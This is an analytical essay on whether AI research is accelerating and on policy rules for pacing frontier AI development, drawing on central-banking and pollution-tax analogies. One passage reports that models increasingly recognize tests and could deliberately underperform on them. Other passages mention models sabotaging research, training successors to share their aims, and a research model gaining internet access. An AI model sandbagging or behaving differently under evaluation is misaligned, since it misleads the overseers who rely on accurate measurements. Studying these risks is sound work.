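Public measures of AI progress leave out models that companies haven't released, so Anthropic gave METR access to internal test scores, training data and staff to assess whether AI was speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the assessment, capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

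The public cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The published scores also allow more than one reading. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. That reading implies that progress will continue at a faster pace, rather than returning to its earlier pace after the jump.

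Another objection is that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be only weak evidence that AI is now building its successors. Using Epoch AI's index, nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later.

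Google DeepMind has its own capability index, which outsiders cannot recompute. According to the news site Decrypt, the company reported in October that the index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI's help could be a major factor even while the index rises steadily, if research is getting harder and the company needs more and more of that help to keep its pace.

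### Where the gauges disagree

| Gauge | Latest reading of the pace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Doubling every 3.5 to 4 months, compared with 7 in the original estimate | Covers mostly work that is easy to check |
| Epoch AI's index | Faster since 2024, with no further change as of August 2026 | Arbitrary units; public models only |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling about 7 times faster since February 2026 | Ignores reinforcement learning |
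| Anthropic's capability scores | About twice as fast since October 2025 | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Steady as of October 2026 | Outsiders cannot recompute it |

The sharpest conflict is between OpenAI's loss and the capability indexes. In 2024 the indexes rose faster while loss barely changed. In 2026 loss fell rapidly, but METR wrote on December 5 that neither its own index nor Epoch AI's showed a matching change. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that getting better at this can raise test scores with little change in loss.

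Suppose that better reasoning added 8 points to an index in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 reasoning added 2 and pretraining added 8. Pretraining would be contributing four times as much as before, yet the index would rise by 10 points in both years. A regulator who looked only at pretraining loss would see an emergency in a year that looked ordinary to one who looked only at the index. Neither could predict the next year without knowing whether progress in reasoning will recover.

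Models may also behave differently during tests. METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. The models often notice that the setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which would make progress look slower than it is. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable to this, since it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text rather than how it behaves on a task.

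### Acting on a gauge that may be wrong

Central banks have a similar problem with the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Statisticians can measure production, but they have to estimate capacity. In 2002 the economists Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden compared US estimates available at the time with later ones and found that the revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revisions came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, without later data, rather than from corrections to the production figures.

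Orphanides has argued that such errors contributed to the high inflation of the 1970s. The Federal Reserve believed that the economy had far more spare capacity than it did, so it kept interest rates too low. The Taylor rule lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point for each percent that output is below capacity. If a central bank overestimates the shortfall by 5 percentage points, the rule sets the rate 2.5 points too low.

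The newest AI measurements also come from the ends of their data series. METR's suspicion about 2024 was right, but confirming it took many more models. The February 2026 break in OpenAI's loss depends on the last few of 13 models.

A policymaker should not ignore such a reading, or accept it in full. The standard rule is

best estimate = expected pace + w × (reading − expected pace)

with

w = σ² / (σ² + n²)

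where σ is how far the true pace typically differs from what the policymaker expected, and n is how far the gauge typically misses. (Both are standard deviations, and the rule assumes that the gauge is right on average.)

Suppose a government expects an index to rise by 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3. A new reading puts the pace at 20, but its error has a standard deviation of 4. The reading gets a weight of 9/25, or 0.36, so the best estimate is 13.6 points a year. If a second gauge with independent errors of the same size also reads 20, the estimate rises to 15.3. If it reads 10 instead, the estimate falls to 12.6. But two gauges built from the same tests will tend to have the same errors, so their agreement should count for much less.

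The rule also explains why people can draw different conclusions from the same chart. Someone who already thought that large changes of pace were common, with a σ of 10, would give the first reading a weight of 0.86 and estimate a pace of 18.6. To agree, the two would have to settle how likely an explosive speed-up was before the data arrived, because more argument about the chart would not resolve their difference.

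In 2003 Lars Svensson and Michael Woodford showed how a central bank should use such an estimate. The noise in a figure for output should affect how strongly the bank responds to that figure, but not how strongly it responds to its best estimate of capacity. This is certainty equivalence again, as with the guest who had an unreliable thermometer. The government in the example should impose the policy it would choose if it knew that the pace was 13.6, because reducing its response further would count the same doubt twice. It would be easy to make the same mistake with METR's assessment of Anthropic by discounting the factor of two for uncertainty, when METR reached that figure by weighing the conflicting evidence.

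### Responding to changes instead of levels

Another remedy is to respond to changes in a quantity when nobody can measure its level. Suppose a central bank believes that output was 8 percent below capacity last quarter and is 7 percent below it now, while the true figures are 3 and 2 percent. Its estimate of the gap is 5 points too large both times, but it is right that the gap narrowed by 1 point, so the error doesn't affect a rule that responds to the change.

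Carl Walsh studied rules of this kind in 2003 and called them speed limit policies. Under these rules, a central bank tightens policy when demand grows faster than the economy's capacity, whatever the size of the gap between the two. (Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is instead a cap on the scale a technology may reach.) Walsh's main argument was that a central bank that aims to limit changes in the gap will keep policy tight for longer after a burst of inflation, and that companies that expect this will raise their prices less.

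Orphanides and John Williams made the argument from ignorance in 2002. They considered rules in the form

change in interest rate = α × (inflation − target) − β × (change in unemployment)

where α and β are positive numbers. The central bank does not have to know the normal rate of unemployment or the normal rate of interest, both of which it can badly misjudge. In their model of the US economy, underestimating one's ignorance of these numbers did considerably more harm than overestimating it, which made a rule that avoided them attractive.

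Nobody knows what level of AI capability existing safeguards can handle, but a government might be able to tell whether capability is growing faster than the safeguards. ErnestScribbler's results are encouraging because a timing error that more than doubles every horizon does not change the doubling time. A government could therefore limit how quickly horizons double without knowing how long they really are.

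This works only if the error stays the same. If METR recruited faster workers for its harder tasks, the error would grow with the horizons and distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data. Fithian's uneven scale causes a similar problem, since the same tenfold increase can represent a small improvement or a large one.

Changes are also a poor guide when each reading has a new, unrelated error. If n is the typical error of one reading and ρ is the correlation between one reading's error and the next, the variance of the error in the change is

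2n²(1 − ρ).

That is smaller than n², the variance of a single reading, only when ρ is above one-half. Errors in estimates of economic capacity easily meet this condition because they last for years, but errors from a small sample of text or a lucky test result may not.

Much of the argument about AI is over acceleration, a change in the rate of progress. Measuring it takes at least three readings, and if their errors are independent, the variance of the result is six times that of a single reading. A test that is typically off by 1 point on a model's level will typically be off by 1.4 points on the latest change and by 2.4 on the acceleration. This helps explain why researchers can agree fairly well on which models are strongest but still disagree about whether progress has sped up.

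Averaging over a longer period would help. With an error of 1 point per reading, two readings three months apart give the yearly pace to within about 5.7 points, while two readings a year apart give it to within 1.4. But if horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold during that year, and a government would get a reliable measurement of the pace only after much of the growth it wanted to control had happened.

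A rule based only on changes would also leave an existing danger in place. If models were already too capable for their safeguards, it would keep the gap from widening but never close it. The rule Orphanides and Williams studied avoids this problem because it also responds to inflation, which eventually shows a central bank that it has misjudged the economy's capacity. The nearest equivalent in AI is a run of serious incidents. A government would not want to wait for those, so it would probably have to combine a limit on growth with measures tied to a level, such as waiting periods that begin when a model reaches a given capability.

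## Rules for setting the pace, and how much safety the delay buys

The available measures of AI capability give conflicting results, so most proposals for pacing would restrict something easier to check, such as how companies use their computers. Nobody knows exactly how much delay such a rule would cause, or how much researchers could improve safety in the extra time.

### What each rule limits

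One proposal would cap the share of compute that a company may use for capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. Under their plan, it might cut capability research to 19 percent and raise the share for serving customers to 51 percent.

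An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would set minimums instead, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Most projects mix safety and capability research, so regulators would struggle to tell them apart. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for it alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

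Any such rule depends on knowing what the computers are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that so do most rules that never mention compute, because a company could break them on unmonitored machines. Lifland wants companies to regularly report how they use their compute, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a significantly more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project had suggested about nine months. If new models double the speed of research every eight months, research with a two-month-old model runs at 84 percent of the speed possible with the newest one. If the doubling takes two months, it runs at half the speed. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, so people who doubt that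 recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

Other rules try to limit danger directly. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must stop until it has dealt with their concerns. A risk ceiling expresses the same judgment as a maximum probability of harm. The AI Futures Project's example is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, based on a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. The group calls this enormously high, since US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

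A company under a risk ceiling could gain time by choosing a less efficient but safer design, while under a compute cap it would get no credit for that choice. In August the AI Futures Project considered a risk ceiling ideal if regulators could carry it out well. But it warned that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked.

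By November the group's blog was advising against safety cases for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Blocking a dangerous model also doesn't stop thieves from using a research method they have already copied. Westover's more basic objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve weak cases, and companies would then continue as before with official approval.

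| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Compute available for building stronger models | How fast capability grows, and how dangerous it is |
| Waiting period | Minimum age of the models that do AI research | How much research slows down |
| Safety case | The evidence needed to continue | How long the work takes, and whether the evidence is sound |
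| Monthly risk ceiling | The estimated danger in each month | The length of the delay, and the total danger |

### Prices, quantities and the remaining uncertainty

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose a government wants factories to remove smoke from their exhaust but doesn't know what this will cost. It can order them to remove 6 tons, which fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Or it can tax smoke at 6 per ton, so that factories keep removing it until another ton would cost more than 6. The government then knows the cost of the last ton, but not how many tons the factories will remove. If each ton costs 1 more to remove than the one before, and the government has misjudged all of these costs by 2, the factories will remove 4 or 8 tons instead of the expected 6.

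Neither method removes the uncertainty, so the government has to decide where it would do less harm. Let B be how steeply the harm from each further ton of smoke rises, and C how steeply the cost of removing each further ton rises. Compared with what a fully informed government would achieve,

average loss under the tax / average loss under the order = (B/C)².

If B is three times C, the tax does nine times as badly as the order, and the reverse is true if B is a third of C. The government should fix the amount of smoke if a little too much smoke would be disastrous, and fix the price if a little too much cleaning would be ruinous.

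Gan applies the idea to pacing, where the unknown is safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard of present and later models. A cap on research compute fixes when models reach each level of capability, but the risk varies with safety productivity, whereas a risk ceiling fixes the monthly hazard and the delay varies. In Gan's scenario, keeping to one such ceiling takes a year of delay if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive.

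By Weitzman's reasoning, a government that would lose everything if a rival caught up should fix the length of the delay, while one that has plenty of time but could not survive a dangerous month should fix the hazard. But a compute cap fixes the dates in Gan's model only because the model's regulator knows exactly how compute turns into capability. A real regulator lacks that knowledge, so a cap would leave both the dates and the risk uncertain.

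### Two promises that depend on an unknown

Gan's model follows a laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the laboratory gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. The period then lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when models are most capable and improving fastest.

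Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The hazard rate is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model and k is the step hazard of each unit of capability. Adding about 0.69 to S cuts the hazard in half.

Gan has no measurement of safety productivity, so the estimate starts from a guess by the AI Futures Project. The project supposed, for the sake of example, that careful regulation could reduce the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this as the effect of a one-year pause at the start. To match that reduction, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of compute must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so a laboratory that moved all its compute into safety research would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

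Before anyone knows the true productivity, the regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, to limit the risk that a rival catches up.

Without any protection, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.84 times. At the fitted productivity of safety research, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.94 months, so all of them take 17.2 months. The promises allow 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises.

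Productivity of 0.57 may still be too low, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the models. Gan therefore considers a plan in which the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Because the laboratory's compute has grown by then, the original path needs only an eighth of it, and the rest continues to go to safety research. This plan fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Nobody has shown whether any plan would succeed if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

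A regulator could make both promises if a month of ordinary safety research were certain to remove at least 5.8 percent of later hazard. If a month might remove less than 4.8 percent, the regulator would have to drop or loosen one of the promises.

At 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan's plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full speed at the fitted value. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, even though they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is small because the services are worth far more in the later years, after models have improved and compute has grown. If the period would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers lose 43 percent.

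Better evidence about how productive safety research is would let a regulator keep the promises with less initial research and a smaller loss of services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, it would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years.

### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are judgments, and the most important one came from a worked example whose authors described themselves as highly uncertain. The 75 percent figure is also high. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure leaves the two productivity floors unchanged only because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, a lower figure would make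 that ceiling easier to meet.

Gan's plan also requires more productive research if safety knowledge goes out of date. If half of it is useless by the time models reach the final level, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to slightly above the fitted value. The plan devotes its first year to studying the weakest model in the scenario, so it depends on those lessons holding for much stronger models.

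In the model, compute keeps growing whatever the laboratory does. But a company without customers for 30 months would have trouble paying for that growth, and without it much less compute would be available for safety later in the plan. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and it represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline.

Compliance is far from certain. Karpf points out that supervisors inside banks have power because the government put them there and can impose large fines. Evaluators working at an AI company without such backing might be so badly paid by comparison that they apply for jobs at the company. If the company's investors paid them well, they would not be independent.

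### When a month of delay helps

According to Gan, a month's delay reduces the total hazard by approximately

m × A − w

where A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month's research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current model for that month. This assumes that the laboratory then continues on the same path as before.

At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month of delay saves about 0.117 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The saving then declines and becomes negative just before the end of month 16. By then the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the path remains, that waiting adds more hazard than research can remove.

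The benefit of a month's delay also depends on how the laboratory uses its compute during that month. If it moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, a month's delay at the start saves 0.255, and delay stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, safety learning falls to half its usual speed, and delay stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with extra safety research therefore works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the risk to 15 percent. The main argument for waiting is that stronger models may be better subjects for safety research. But even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is best. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent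 for an immediate pause.

The AI Futures Project reached the opposite view about timing. It would prefer to slow down late, when smarter AI can help with safety, and objected that a fixed cap on research compute gains most of its extra time at low levels of capability. Bostrom's plan to hurry to AGI and then pause rests on a similar belief. Gan's result suggests that the case for slowing down late requires later research to be much more productive and early findings to transfer badly. A late pause cannot undo risks the laboratory has already taken, so it may come too late to keep a promise about monthly risk.

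If safety research achieves nothing, a compute cap raises the risk in the scenario by about 5 percentage points, because models spend longer at each dangerous level. An early one-year pause lowers the risk by about 5 points, but only because the laboratory restarts with more compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster. That benefit disappears if moving faster makes each step more dangerous.

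### The same delay can buy very different amounts of safety

Gan also compares six rules, five of them adjusted to use exactly a year of delay. The other moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing development. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in both columns.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | At half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% |
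| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% |
| More safety compute, taken from customers, with no delay | 46% | 60% |
| Pause, with all compute given to customers | 63% | 67% |
| Risk ceiling, with the laboratory slowing down when it reaches it | 65% | 96% |
| Research only with older models | 68% | 81% |

Rules that put much more compute into safety research early do best. Moving compute to safety without any delay beats a one-year pause in which the company only serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines that choice more fully and finds that taking safety compute from customers, within a limited budget for lost services, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Each result is within one percentage point of what the best rule tested that also cuts capability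 research achieves.

The risk ceiling does poorly in the table because of how the laboratory complies with it. The laboratory runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then stays close to it for many months. Thirty months at the ceiling would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. At the fitted value, Gan's learn-first plan keeps to the same ceiling and also uses a year of delay, but it leaves a risk of only 2 percent. A limit on total hazard over the whole period would prevent risk from building up at the ceiling, although assessors would then have to estimate the danger of models that don't exist yet.

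The waiting-period rule does badly for a related reason. Research with older models causes delay mostly near the end, when running the current model is most dangerous. This is an argument against using a long waiting period as the only rule, but a weaker one against combining it with more safety research.

### What companies have done so far

The pauses of 2026 were much shorter than a year. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and requires safety cases.

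Those changes address a specific failure, which may be a better use of a short pause than general research. But a company that pauses on its own initiative can restart whenever it chooses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the first temporary slowdowns were a good step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" with serious preventive controls.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. It is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capability research, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei announced these measures on November 30, and they were not a response to an incident.

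Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The model may slightly underestimate the effect. The project also estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.

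A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first of those milestones by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a compute cap of 15 percent starting at the same time would gain about a year. They think even that is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more lasting.

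In Gan's scenario, stopping for 2 or 3 days at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point, and stopping for 2 months would lower it from 75 to about 69 percent. The small delays are therefore worth something if the danger is close to that large. They may be more valuable as practice, since Lifland thinks the 14-day experiment will teach companies how to manage a longer delay.

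### Why developers race

A developer that slows down loses some of its chance of leading the market, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what this does to three competing laboratories. Each accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

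Here N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly gain from having profits sooner, 0.25 percent. κ is the strength of the contest, with each month of head start raising a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 7.5 percent. π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, one-half. The first term contains N because each laboratory takes into account only 1/N of the hazard its speed creates, here a third.

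With these numbers, a competing laboratory will accept a month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of hazard. Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories and is chosen to maximize their joint profits, the threshold would be 0.0025. The race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, while development under the common rule takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk.

Gan set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed full speed, so the model is not evidence that competition explains the speed of real companies. It is more useful for comparing remedies. If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. The result gives limited support to Irving's hope that one company's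 stop will make the next one easier.

Safety standards without a speed limit also reduce risk less than they seem to. Gan's example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no penalties and no speed limit. If such an agreement raised every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in Gan's model would fall only to 54 percent, because the laboratories would use some of the added safety to race faster. Publishing every capability finding immediately would end the race, because no laboratory could get ahead, but it would also give the findings to foreign competitors.

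*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that danger, however large, would not stop a race without an agreement. Suppose two developers each value winning at 10 and losing at 0, and whoever deploys first creates a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that each values at −100. A developer that goes first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. If it lets the other go first, it expects −20. Going first is better by 8, and would still be better by 8 if each valued the catastrophe at −1,000,000, because both developers suffer it whoever causes it.

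If neither developer deploys, both get zero, which is better than −12, so a developer that trusts its rival to wait should wait too. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model can still decide whether to start racing, while Tan's are already in a race and expect each other to continue. Verification matters so much because it could move developers from Tan's situation to the one in the 2025 model.

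The cancellation also requires the rival to be equally dangerous. If the rival's system had only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, letting the rival go first would give −10, and standing aside would be better. A developer that considers itself the most careful has an incentive to go first, and most of the leading companies describe themselves as careful.

Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause to others, or sharing the winner's prize. Liability might restrain a company, but a court could not easily impose it on a government. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's September pause is a partial counterexample, since the company stopped after an incident without waiting for an agreement, though for only 11 days.

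### Whether one country can slow down alone

The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. The United States could therefore delay on its own for roughly a year at most before China caught up. The deadline in Gan's model comes from this estimate. The group would have the United States speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

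Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead in months is the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI models take over research and other work, more compute will mean more researchers, experiments and AI workers. The United States could therefore recover lost ground quickly. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including that China might pool its compute while US companies cannot. If five US companies split the country's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China.

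Security could matter as much as speed. The AI Futures Project notes that US companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might give China stronger models to steal. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead. Fist and Khan also want to extend the American lead, so that the government has more time to manage automated research. One reader objected that extending the lead could mean more of the capability work that pacing is supposed to restrain. Extending it through better security and tighter chip controls, rather than faster research, would avoid that problem.

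These writers mostly agree that the United States has room for some delay on its own. They disagree more about whether that delay would be enough, and Lifland doubts that it would. In Gan's scenario, a one-year delay is enough to lower the risk to 2 percent if the laboratory uses the year for safety research and the productivity of that research matches the fitted value. If the laboratory delays by a year but keeps safety research at 5 percent of compute, the risk is still 47 percent.

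The other unknown is how China would respond. China might match an American slowdown, either for its own safety or because it would have less to copy, or it might use the time to catch up. A government could find out by starting with a short delay and watching how far the gap narrows, as long as it could measure the gap and kept the ability to speed up again.
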